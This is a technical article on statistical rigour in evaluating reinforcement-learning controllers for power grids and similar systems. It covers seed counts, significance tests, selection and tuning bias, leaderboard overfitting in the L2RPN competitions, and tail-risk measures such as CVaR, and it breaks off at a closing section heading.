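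On power grids, the performance gap between two controllers may vary widely across scenarios. In tests by Van der Sar and colleagues, controllers that saw only line loads ranked first when no opponent disrupted the grid and last when one did. A test set that mixed calm and disrupted weeks would therefore include some weeks where these controllers did better than the others and some where they did worse.

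### How many training runs a comparison needs

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls below that threshold half the time. For the test to have 80% power, meaning that it detects the gap in 80% of experiments, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

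With *n* runs per method and a variance of σ² between runs, the standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n). Setting the gap Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

In the invented example with 24 shared scenarios, σ² is the seed component plus 1/24 of the combined interaction and noise components: 0.0064 + 0.0244/24 = 0.0074. The first row of the table follows from the rule. The other rows use an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 for the true gap across scenarios.

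| Claim | Seeds per method for a gap of 0.10 | Seeds per method for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| On these 24 scenarios | 12 | 47 |
| In future operation, tested on 24 scenarios | 45 | No number is enough |
| In future operation, tested on 48 scenarios | 18 | No number is enough |
| In future operation, tested on 96 scenarios | 13 | 159 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed in the first row. In the other rows, adding scenarios can save many training runs. The rule assumes σ² is known, and estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per method.

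*What Broke & Why* applies the rule to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where the measured standard deviation between runs is 0.05. Detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Many published improvements are about 2 points, but almost no team runs a hundred seeds.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, brought sample-size planning into deep reinforcement learning, a year after Henderson and colleagues publicised the problem of variance between runs. They recommend a pilot study to estimate the variance, but warn that a small pilot tends to underestimate it. Five runs can easily give a standard deviation 40% too low. In one of their examples, that error reduces the planned sample from 17 runs to 7. They therefore suggest doing at least 20 pilot runs, more than most teams use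 for their final comparison, and then using more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

In a follow-up paper, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated thousands of comparisons to measure statistical power directly. The table gives the share of experiments in which Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, detected a true gap. The scores had a bell-shaped distribution, and the gap is given in multiples of the standard deviation between runs.

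| Runs per method | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

In the invented example, the controllers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.086. A comparison with five seeds per method would therefore usually detect a gap of 17 percentage points, but would usually miss a gap of 9.

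### Three tests on the same ten runs

Suppose five controllers from method A survive 70, 78, 82, 86 and 94% of steps, and five from method B survive 80, 86, 91, 92 and 96% on the same scenarios. The means are 82% and 89%.

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

t = (x̄<sub>B</sub> − x̄<sub>A</sub>) / √(s<sub>A</sub>²/n<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>²/n<sub>B</sub>),

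where s² is the variance between a method's runs. Here *t* is 7/4.86 = 1.44. The test compares this value with a t-distribution, a bell curve whose heavier tails allow for the uncertainty in the estimated variances. The p-value is 0.19, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.5 to 18.5 points. Welch's test lets one method vary more than the other, but it assumes independent runs and roughly bell-shaped scores. With three runs it detects little, as the power table shows. Colas and colleagues still found it the most robust of the tests they tried. When one method's scores were strongly skewed, its rate of false positives rose from 5% to about 10%, so they suggest a stricter threshold, such as 1%.

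A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If the two methods were identical, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and every division of the ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. Of the 126 such divisions, 27 give a difference of at least 7 points, so the p-value is 27/126 = 0.21. With three runs per method there are only ten divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and the test can't reach the 5% level even if every controller from B beats every controller from A. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, so the test can also reject it when the methods have the same mean but one varies more.

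The bootstrap draws five results with replacement from each method, records the difference between the two means, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. For these ten runs it is about 17 points wide, compared with 23 for Welch's test. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because resampling so few results understates how much the runs vary. Colas and colleagues checked this in 2018 by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups and testing for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap falsely detected a difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They advised against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and the 2019 paper raised the minimum to 50.

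One experiment on a simulated running robot produced a false positive when it compared two sets of five runs from the same implementation of DDPG. Welch's test found a significant difference between the sets (p = 0.031), and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero.

No statistical test can make up for runs that a small sample misses. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a navigation task on which about 5% of the controllers trained with DQN performed very badly, so a sample of ten runs had a 60% chance of containing none of them. In one such sample, the t-interval and the bootstrap interval both missed the true mean. An interval that relies on almost no assumptions contained it, but was so wide that separating DQN from another algorithm would have taken as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 using the bootstrap.

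### Tools for three to ten runs

Few laboratories have the resources to run each method 50 times, so Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for measures that work with three to ten runs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see how much the usual summary, the median score across games, varied between samples. They found that reliable conclusions from the median would have required 50 to 100 runs.

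Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the results and averages the rest. It varies less than the median, and a few extreme games don't dominate it. They also proposed the stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. Its intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game, but too narrow with three. They advise against significance tests because a result just short of the threshold doesn't show that two methods are equal, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. Their software library made these measures common. In infrastructure research, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals for controllers of communication networks.

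The favourable view of the bootstrap in this work rests on 26 games with five runs each, which give 130 separately trained controllers to resample, whereas the warnings from Colas and colleagues concern a single task. A power-grid experiment usually resembles the single task, even though its scenarios may look like the games, because one controller runs on all of them and its scores rise and fall together. Resampling each scenario separately treats those scores as independent. In the invented example with five seeds, this would give a standard error below 0.02 for a method's average on the 24 scenarios, while the true value is 0.039. The tester should resample whole controllers, each with all its scenario results.

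The interquartile mean can also hide controllers that fail, which is a drawback for systems where failure does serious harm. If eight of ten controllers survive 90% of steps and two survive 10%, the mean is 74%, but the interquartile mean is 90%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* raises the same concern about DQN, because some DQN controllers learned to jump off a cliff immediately in a simple test world. The paper considers the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. With only three runs on one task, the usual software discards nothing, so the interquartile mean equals the mean.

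Another measure from Agarwal and colleagues, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. In the example with ten runs, B wins 18 of the 25 possible pairings and ties one, which gives 74% if a tie counts as half. The 25 pairings come from only ten runs, so the estimate is uncertain. The measure also counts narrow wins as much as large ones. On Procgen, a set of 16 video-game tasks, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating the older method.

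For an operator who will train a single controller, the probability that a new controller from one method beats a new one from the other may be more informative than a p-value. In the invented example, the two methods do differ by 0.05, but establishing this takes 47 seeds per method. Even with that difference, if the scores are normally distributed, the better method's controller has only about a 66% chance of winning on these scenarios.

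### Ranking many methods

The benchmark paper *CRAX* used fast simulation to train eight methods with 20 seeds each on eight robotics tasks, to find out how many seeds a ranking needs. With three seeds, the methods' 95% intervals overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear. Averaged over the tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Even ±22% is too wide to rank methods that differ by 10%, and on three of the tasks the interval was still near ±30% with ten seeds.

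Ranking six methods also requires 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 54%. The real figure is somewhat lower because the pairs share methods. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 here. It also raises the factor in the sample-size rule from 15.7 to 28.5, so a gap of 0.10 in the invented example needs 22 seeds per method instead of 12. A team that only wants to compare its new method with five older ones has to correct for five tests.

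Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many differences. With 15 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *RLHarness* applies Holm's correction to a main group of 24 tests but does not correct its confidence intervals, so a reader who counts every interval that excludes zero as a difference will find too many.

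A table of ranks should show this uncertainty too. After corrected tests on all pairs, a method's best rank is one plus the number of methods that significantly beat it, and its worst is the total number of methods minus the number it significantly beats. Suppose there are four methods, where A beats C and D, B beats D, and no other difference is significant. A could then rank 1–2, B 1–3, C 2–4 and D 3–4.

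Another way to show the uncertainty is to rank the methods in every bootstrap resample and record how often each method takes each place. Agarwal and colleagues did this for nine algorithms on six robotics tasks, with 200,000 resamples. Most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were said to improve on.

Methods with overlapping ranks aren't necessarily equal. In the example, A beats C, although B's comparisons with both are undecided. To show that two methods perform equally well for practical purposes, a team has to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and find that the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within it. In Lehna and colleagues' grid comparison, the interval for the difference between the learned controller and the best rules would fit within a margin of 3 points but not 1.

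### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes computing time when the difference between the controllers turns out to be large. But testing after every few runs and stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) provides a procedure that corrects for repeated testing. The team trains a batch of, say, five controllers per method and finds the pair of methods with the largest difference. It then shuffles the method labels within each batch many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. If the observed difference is larger, the team declares that pair decided and examines the next. When no further pair passes, it trains another batch for each undecided method. The procedure divides a 5% chance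 of any false positive, across all pairs, among the planned rounds of testing.

The procedure reached 82% power when comparing the algorithms SAC and TD3 on the running robot, using about 12 runs per method on average, whereas fixed tests needed 15 for 80%. It saves more runs when methods differ clearly. On the same task, five runs were enough to distinguish SAC from each of three other algorithms. On a hopping robot, the comparison between SAC and PPO was still undecided after the full budget of 30 runs.

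Mathieu and colleagues describe such undecided pairs as performing equally, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Like any permutation test, the procedure checks whether two distributions are identical. In simulations of methods whose scores had equal means but differently shaped distributions, it found a difference up to 20% of the time. It also handles only one task at a time. For a power grid, the team could score each controller by its average over a fixed set of scenarios, but the conclusion would then apply only to those scenarios.

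### When a few seeds are enough

Many teams justify using three or five seeds by saying that their improvement is large. This is sound if the improvement is large compared with the spread between runs. A comparison using five seeds detects a gap of two standard deviations 77% of the time. A working grid controller may well beat doing nothing by more than that, but a refinement of last year's best method probably won't improve on it by as much.

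A team with three runs can barely estimate the spread of scores. Even if scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one. A large observed gap is also weak evidence of a large true gap. With five runs per method, the observed gap must be about 1.5 standard deviations to pass Welch's test. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, about one experiment in eleven passes, and the observed gap in those experiments is roughly three times the true one.

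Five runs can be a reasonable first batch, provided the team has planned how to continue if the result is unclear. They can establish a large difference in average performance, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

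## How tuning and selection inflate reported scores

Significance tests assume that a team decided what to compare before it saw any scores. In practice, most teams train several controllers, save many copies of each (checkpoints) during training, try dozens of settings and keep whatever scores highest. The highest score is partly due to luck, so the winner tends to score lower when tested again. This selection bias can come from choosing among training seeds, checkpoints, settings or leaderboard submissions.

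### The best of five training runs

In the invented example, a method's controllers survive 80% of steps on average. Suppose a team trains five of them, tests each once on the same 24 scenarios and publishes the best. The difficulty that all five share does not affect which one scores highest, so only the variance between their averages matters, which is again 0.0074 (a standard deviation of 0.086). The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The published controller therefore appears to survive about 90% of steps, which is 1.163 × 0.086 = 0.100 above the method's average.

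Differences between training seeds account for 86% (0.0064/0.0074) of the variance between the five scores. The same share of the winner's 0.100 advantage, 0.086, comes from the controller itself and carries over to new scenarios. The other 0.014 disappears on new scenarios. About 0.008 of it arose because these 24 scenarios happened to suit the winner, and 0.006 came from evaluation noise. Retesting on the same scenarios with new evaluation seeds would remove only the noise.

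| Controllers trained | Winner's apparent advantage | Real | Vanishes on fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.161 | 0.139 | 0.022 |

The 90% figure overstates the winning controller's survival rate by 1.4 percentage points. It overstates the method's average by 10 points, because a new controller trained with the same code will survive 80% of steps on average. A second team that trained the identical method once would therefore, on average, appear to have a method 10 points worse.

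Selecting on fewer scenarios increases the bias and yields a worse controller. With six scenarios, the winner scores 0.119 above average, but its true advantage is only 0.073.

### When an operator may keep the best controller

Clary and colleagues warn that choosing methods by their maximum score favours those with more variable scores. The effect is most severe when a team compares controllers by their best single episode. A controller that always scores 85 then loses to one that scores 60 or 100 with equal probability, although the second averages 80. In their Atari experiments, Clary and colleagues played 100 games with each controller. On *Breakout*, the scores from one algorithm's controllers covered nearly the whole range available in the first level, so a high score in one game was a poor guide to a controller's usual performance.

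Comparing average scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a second method in the invented example has the same mean, but its training seeds have a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.08. The best of its five controllers looks 0.144 better than average, compared with 0.100 for the first method. If both teams publish only their best controller, the more variable method leads by 4 points despite the equal means.

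That lead is real for an operator who can train five controllers and install the best one, because 0.135 of the second winner's advantage carries over to new scenarios, compared with 0.086 of the first's. Variability is a disadvantage for an operator who must install whatever the next run produces. Clary and colleagues do not object to selecting a model for production if the team corrects for the selection, for example by collecting new scores from the winner.

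The operator should therefore report how many controllers it trained and how it chose among them, then retest the chosen one on scenarios it didn't use for selection. With 48 scenarios available, it could select on 24 and retest on the other 24. Selecting on all 48 would yield a controller only 0.3 points better on average. The retest score has no selection bias, but its standard error as an estimate of future performance is 5.2 points with 24 scenarios and 2.6 with 96.

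The retest also works only once. If the operator dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same scenarios, those scenarios become part of the selection. To test whether "train five, keep the best" is a good method, the team has to repeat the whole procedure, for example with five batches of five controllers.

Serré and colleagues trained 14 PPO controllers to build the organisers' example controller for the 2022 power-grid competition. They used validation scenarios to make their choices and reported results on separate test scenarios. Their best single controller scored 22.46 in validation and 26.80 in the test. A combined version, which simulated the actions proposed by all 14 and took the most promising, scored 23.58 in validation and 24.47 in the test, so the order reversed. Both scores rose, probably because the test scenarios were easier for these controllers. A difference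 in difficulty of this size can hide a selection bias of a point or two, so the bias may be present even when scores don't drop from validation to test.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A controller's performance can fall during training, so the last version is not always the best. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared three rules for choosing which version to keep. They trained PPO controllers on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. One rule kept the last version, another kept the version with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes, and the third ran five validation episodes at intervals and kept the version that did best. Validation added about 20% to the simulation time. To measure the true quality of each choice, they ran every version from 500 starting states that the validation episodes had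 not used.

The validation rule selected a better controller than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons and tied in 8%. Excluding ties, it beat the last version in 66% of cases when performance had dropped little from its peak, and in every case when the drop was large. Training scores were a poor basis for choosing a controller, partly because the recent episodes came from several versions of it.

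These results support choosing a checkpoint by validation, but the winning validation score is still too high, especially when it is based on five episodes. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tested each checkpoint on 100 episodes and compared each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five checkpoints. The gap ranged from 5.5 points for one method to 13.6 for another, so the choice of which score to report can change a ranking.

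Luck alone could produce a gap of this size. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and their results are independent, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest will overstate the true rate by about 9 points on average. *BiGym 2.0* used the same 100 evaluation seeds for every checkpoint, which should make the effect smaller. Some of the gap also came from real differences between checkpoints. On a dishwasher-closing task, one method's runs peaked at 97.0% on average but ended at 27.2%. The benchmark reports the average of the last five checkpoints because that rule is fixed in advance.

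Studies of language models find smaller effects. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recalculated its results under three checkpoint rules. Using the best checkpoint for each benchmark instead of one at a fixed point in training added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new methods. The main leads remained, but several differences of less than a point reversed. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) could not establish that selecting a checkpoint beat keeping the final one. It recommends fixing the choice before testing on independent examples.

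### Settings that fit only the tuning seeds

A team that tunes by picking the best of ten settings and then retrains loses the benefit of a lucky training seed, whereas an operator who keeps the best of five trained controllers retains it because the weights are fixed. Suppose the ten settings in the invented example are equally good, and the team tries each with one training seed. The best setting looks 0.133 better than average, but this advantage disappears when the team retrains. With three seeds per setting, the false advantage falls to 0.077.

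Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured this loss directly. On Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing upwards, they used automatic tools to tune up to 11 settings of PPO, then retrained with new seeds. The tools included random search and DEHB, which screens many combinations of settings with short training runs and continues the most promising. The table shows average results over five repeats of the tuning process, where lower numbers are better.

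| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

With one, three or five tuning seeds, DEHB appeared to find better settings than random search, but its settings were far worse on new seeds. More tuning seeds did not reliably help. Random search improved with three seeds and then levelled off, while DEHB got worse. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Hertel, Baldi and Gillen, 2020) had already found on two small tasks that running each setting more than once did not lead to settings that worked better across seeds. Settings tuned on several seeds therefore still need a final test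 on new ones.

Tuning with too few seeds can also make a study's conclusions unstable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six groups of tasks and then compared algorithms on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more when the experiments used three seeds to choose settings than when they used 100.

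Some recent papers use different seeds for tuning and evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned every method, including the baselines, with four seeds and then ran the chosen settings with ten new ones. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used separate seeds for its 200 tuning trials.

The same separation should apply to scenarios. Grid controllers have settings that a team can tune without retraining, such as the line load at which the neural network takes over from the hand-written rules. Serré and colleagues tried several values of this threshold on their validation scenarios and chose 99% of a line's limit. If they had tuned it on the test scenarios, the test score would have included any chance advantage that value had on those scenarios. Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world study also avoided this problem by holding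 back its test maps.

Tuning on test data may do less harm than textbooks suggest, according to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 supervised models on image and language tasks, choosing among 30 settings once with validation data and once with test data. On the two image benchmarks, both methods gave the same test score in 41% and 48% of cases, nearly always because both led to the same setting. The average gain from tuning on test data was usually smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Rankings barely changed when all models were tuned on test data, but comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data was still unfair.

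This evidence may not carry over to infrastructure controllers. The supervised data sets contained between 2,767 and 60,000 examples, whereas a grid test may have 24 scenarios, and reinforcement-learning runs vary more than supervised ones. Comparing the bias with the noise of a single run also understates the importance of the bias, because averaging over more runs reduces the noise but not the bias.

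### Unequal tuning of learned controllers and rules

A new method can also outscore the baseline because its designers tuned it more thoroughly. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied ten algorithms that learn from recorded data without interacting with a simulator, trying up to 200 settings for each algorithm on each of 114 data sets. In 92% of algorithm and data set pairs, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal.

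Tuning also changed the order of the algorithms. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded decisions, often came near the bottom of earlier rankings. After tuning, it reached the middle on continuous-control tasks, and a version that imitates only the better episodes came first on Atari games. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the score improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. A team that stops tuning when scores level off may therefore still rank the algorithms wrongly.

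Power-grid research has a similar problem with rule-based baselines. In the robustness track of the 2020 competition, according to Marot and colleagues, the winning learned controller scored 59.26 and the organisers' expert system about 25. But another team's rule-based controller came fifth with 41.38, which cuts the apparent advantage of learning from 34 points to 18. In the adaptability track, which tested unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy, a simple rule-based controller that simulated an ordered list of 200 actions and did no learning came second, with 49.32 to the winner's 51.06. Lehna and colleagues later improved another team's rules until they matched a learned controller.

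Poor tuning can also hurt learned controllers. In van der Sar and colleagues' results, a change of training settings reversed a ranking. Eimer and colleagues recommend the same tuning budget for every method, including baselines, but the budgets they found in practice differed widely. The designers of one video-game algorithm had used 810 training runs to tune it by hand, while DEHB, an automated tuning method, matched or beat their settings on average with 16 to 64 runs.

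An equal tuning budget is harder to define when only one of the controllers needs training. If a training run takes as much computing time as 100 test episodes, trying 30 settings of a learned controller on 24 scenarios takes the equivalent of 3,720 episodes. The same time would be enough to test 155 versions of a rule-based controller on those scenarios. Testing more versions makes it more likely that the team finds a better one, but also that it picks one that scored well by chance. Both controllers therefore need a final test on scenarios that were not used to tune either of them.

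*Position* (2026) describes another hidden advantage of tuning in simulation. A team can reset the simulator after a bad trial and discard the result, but if a controller were learning while running a real system, every failed trial would affect that system. A score obtained after extensive tuning is therefore weak evidence of how such a controller would perform while it is still learning.

### Repeated submissions and the L2RPN competitions

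A public leaderboard lets many teams tune on the same hidden scenarios. A team learns something about the scenarios from every score and can keep the changes that raise its score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) explains that this is why the team leading a public leaderboard is often not the final winner, and recommends giving participants less feedback.

The L2RPN organisers have separated feedback from the final test since their first competition. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants saw their score on each validation scenario and the step at which the grid collapsed. The organisers then ranked them on ten new scenarios and revealed only the total score.

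By 2020 the competition had three phases. During the warm-up, teams tried out the software and the organisers fixed problems. In the development phase, the evaluation conditions stayed fixed, and teams could submit repeatedly to see their scores and survival times on 24 hidden weekly scenarios. The final ranking used 24 new scenarios, drawn from the same distribution and chosen by the same method. Under the 2022 rules on CodaLab, the platform that hosted the competition, only a team's last successful submission goes to the final test, and only once, so a team cannot test several controllers there and keep the best result.

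Teams made more than 2,700 submissions during the 2020 development phase, about 42 for each of the 64 teams on the leaderboard. In Lehna and colleagues' experiments on the robustness track, one controller's score had a standard deviation of about 4 points across evaluation seeds. If the server had drawn new outages for every submission, a team could have submitted the same controller 42 times and expected its best score to be about 9 points above its true average. With fixed outages, resubmitting the same controller would not raise its score, but a team could adapt the controller to those outages.

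However, ranks changed little between the phases. The retrospective by Marot and colleagues reports that the best teams finished in the same order on both tracks, with similar scores. The exception was UN_aiGridOp, which had won a separate prize for openly shared submissions during development and then lost 10 points in the final test through overfitting. The winner of the robustness track had gained about 10 points in the last days of development and kept that gain on the new scenarios.

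This is good evidence that the leading teams had not merely fitted their controllers to the development scenarios, but weaker evidence that every place in the final ranking was deserved. The winner of the robustness track finished more than 12 points ahead of the second team, but in the adaptability track only 0.06 points separated second and third place, and that order could easily have been due to luck in both phases. Reported scores also differ between sources. The second team in the robustness track has 46.89 points on the final leaderboard but 52.42 in a table in the retrospective's appendix, which was taken from another paper. The top three are in the same order in both.

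The protection applies only to the official final test. CodaLab later reopened the 2022 competition in a "legacy phase" and invited newcomers to try to beat the best entries. A team that submits repeatedly in that phase can choose its best result, which the original entrants could not do. A newcomer can't avoid the problem by comparing its score with one from another year, because each competition used different time series, as Marchesini and colleagues point out.

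## Measuring reliability when failures are rare and costly

Retesting on fresh scenarios gives an unbiased estimate of a controller's average performance, but good weeks can offset a blackout in that average. A controller that runs the grid at low cost but occasionally causes a blackout can earn the same average as one that costs slightly more and never fails.

### Two controllers with the same average score

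On the competition scale, completing a week at the reference cost earns 80 points. In an invented example, an economical controller scores 80 in 95% of weeks and 0 in the other 5%, when the grid collapses. A cautious controller completes every week, scoring 70 in 30% of weeks, 76 in 40% and 82 in 30%. Both average 76 points, but the economical controller causes two or three blackouts a year.

| Measure | Economical controller | Cautious controller |
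|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76 | 76 |
| Failure probability | 5% | 0% |
| 10th percentile | 80 | 70 |
| 1st percentile | 0 | 70 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 40 | 70 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 58.6 | 71.4 |
| Mean minus one median absolute deviation | 76 | 70 |

The failure probability is the share of scenarios that end in failure. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for when a failure happens, so a collapse on Monday morning counts the same as one on Sunday night.

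A percentile is the score that a chosen share of outcomes falls below. The economical controller looks better at the 10th percentile because its blackouts affect only 5% of weeks. A low percentile reveals failures only if it is below the failure probability, which the tester usually doesn't know in advance.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes:

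CVaR<sub>α</sub> = (1/α) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>α</sup> q(u) du,

where q(u) is the score that a share *u* of outcomes falls below. For the economical controller, the worst 10% of weeks are half blackouts and half ordinary weeks, so their mean is 40. CVaR gets worse when failures become either more frequent or more severe. Papers often write it as the average of all scores at or below the percentile, which goes wrong when many scores are tied. Here the 10th percentile is 80, every week scores 80 or less, and the formula returns the ordinary mean of 76. Survival rates have the same problem because many episodes end at exactly 100%.

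The lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean. It penalises the economical controller if the spread is the standard deviation. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median, has the opposite effect. Most of the economical controller's weeks score exactly 80, so its median absolute deviation is zero and the bound subtracts nothing from its mean, despite its blackouts.

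These are the true values, but small tests estimate the lower tail badly. In a 24-week test, the worst 5% is about one week. The economical controller would complete every week in 29% of such tests (0.95<sup>24</sup>), matching the cautious controller's failure rate of zero and looking better on every other measure in the table.

### Bad training runs, bad weeks and bad moments

Suppose a team trains 20 controllers, tests each on 100 week-long scenarios and sees 100 blackouts in the 2,000 episodes. The overall failure rate is 5% whether one controller failed in every scenario or all 20 failed in the same five weeks. In the first case, the team can discard the controller. In the second, it needs better training, or a person or rule to take over, because it can't avoid difficult weeks. The team should therefore calculate tail measures separately across controllers, using each one's average,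 and across scenarios for the controller it plans to install.

An episode's score may not reflect danger within the episode. A grid that runs for hours just below its limits and then recovers still has a survival rate of 100%. The highest line load, the time in overload and the number of unsafe actions that a safety check blocked show how close the controller came to failing.

Counting blocked actions reveals unsafe behaviour that a count of actual failures would miss. *FLARE* (2026), a benchmark in which language models restore power on a local distribution network, runs a power-flow check on every proposed action. The check rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action reached the simulated network. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds a similar check to a learned grid controller,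 because standard training maximises expected reward and gives no firm guarantee in rare disturbances. A tester should score the controller and the check together, since the operator would install both, but count the blocked actions separately.

### Early measures of spread and risk

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures that separate some of these sources of variation. It measures spread with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, and risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the results in the worst tail.

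| Where the results vary | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive checks | CVaR of sudden drops, and of drops from the highest score so far |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' scores | CVaR of the final scores |
| Between episodes of a finished controller | Interquartile range of the episode scores | CVaR of the episode scores |

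None of these measures covers what happens inside an episode. Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 test episodes for each finished controller. SAC and TD3 had the highest median scores but did relatively poorly on both measures for finished controllers. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always significantly.

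This was good evidence that a high typical score doesn't imply reliability. But the comparison used ranks averaged over tasks, which don't show whether any of the algorithms is reliable enough to use. The Atari data also had only five runs per game, so CVaR for the worst 20% of runs is the worst run. The interquartile range misses any failure that affects fewer than a quarter of results. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would miss only those that affect fewer than one result in 20.

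The lower confidence bound entered the discussion with Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*. Their example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. A second robot cooks a plainer breakfast every day and has the same average. To let users choose between such policies, they proposed

LCB = mean − *k* × spread,

where the user picks the weight *k*. The name comes from a method for optimising uncertain functions, and the result isn't the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean.

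Flageat and colleagues tested SAC, TD3, evolution strategies (ES) and R-ES. ES tries many random variations of a network's weights and moves towards the better ones. R-ES also penalises variation during training. The team trained each method with ten seeds and ran every finished controller 256 times. The table shows the results for a simulated four-legged robot with random starting positions. Each column is an average across seeds, leaving out the extremes, so the columns don't combine exactly.

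| Method | Mean return | Median absolute deviation | LCB with *k* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |

SAC falls from first to third place only because the weight *k* is so large. Its typical deviation is less than 2 points in 7,269, and *k* has to exceed roughly 1,300 before R-ES overtakes it. Few users would give up 2,000 points of return to remove so little variation. When the noise affected the robot's actions instead, SAC's deviation was 119 and a weight of about 17 was enough. The ranking therefore depends on the user's choice of *k*, which the user must justify.

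The choice of spread measure is a more serious problem for infrastructure. Flageat and colleagues preferred the median absolute deviation because a few unusual episodes don't distort it, but a test of a system that must not fail should detect those episodes. A controller that fails in one episode out of seven has a median absolute deviation of zero if its other episodes all score the same.

### What a test without failures can establish

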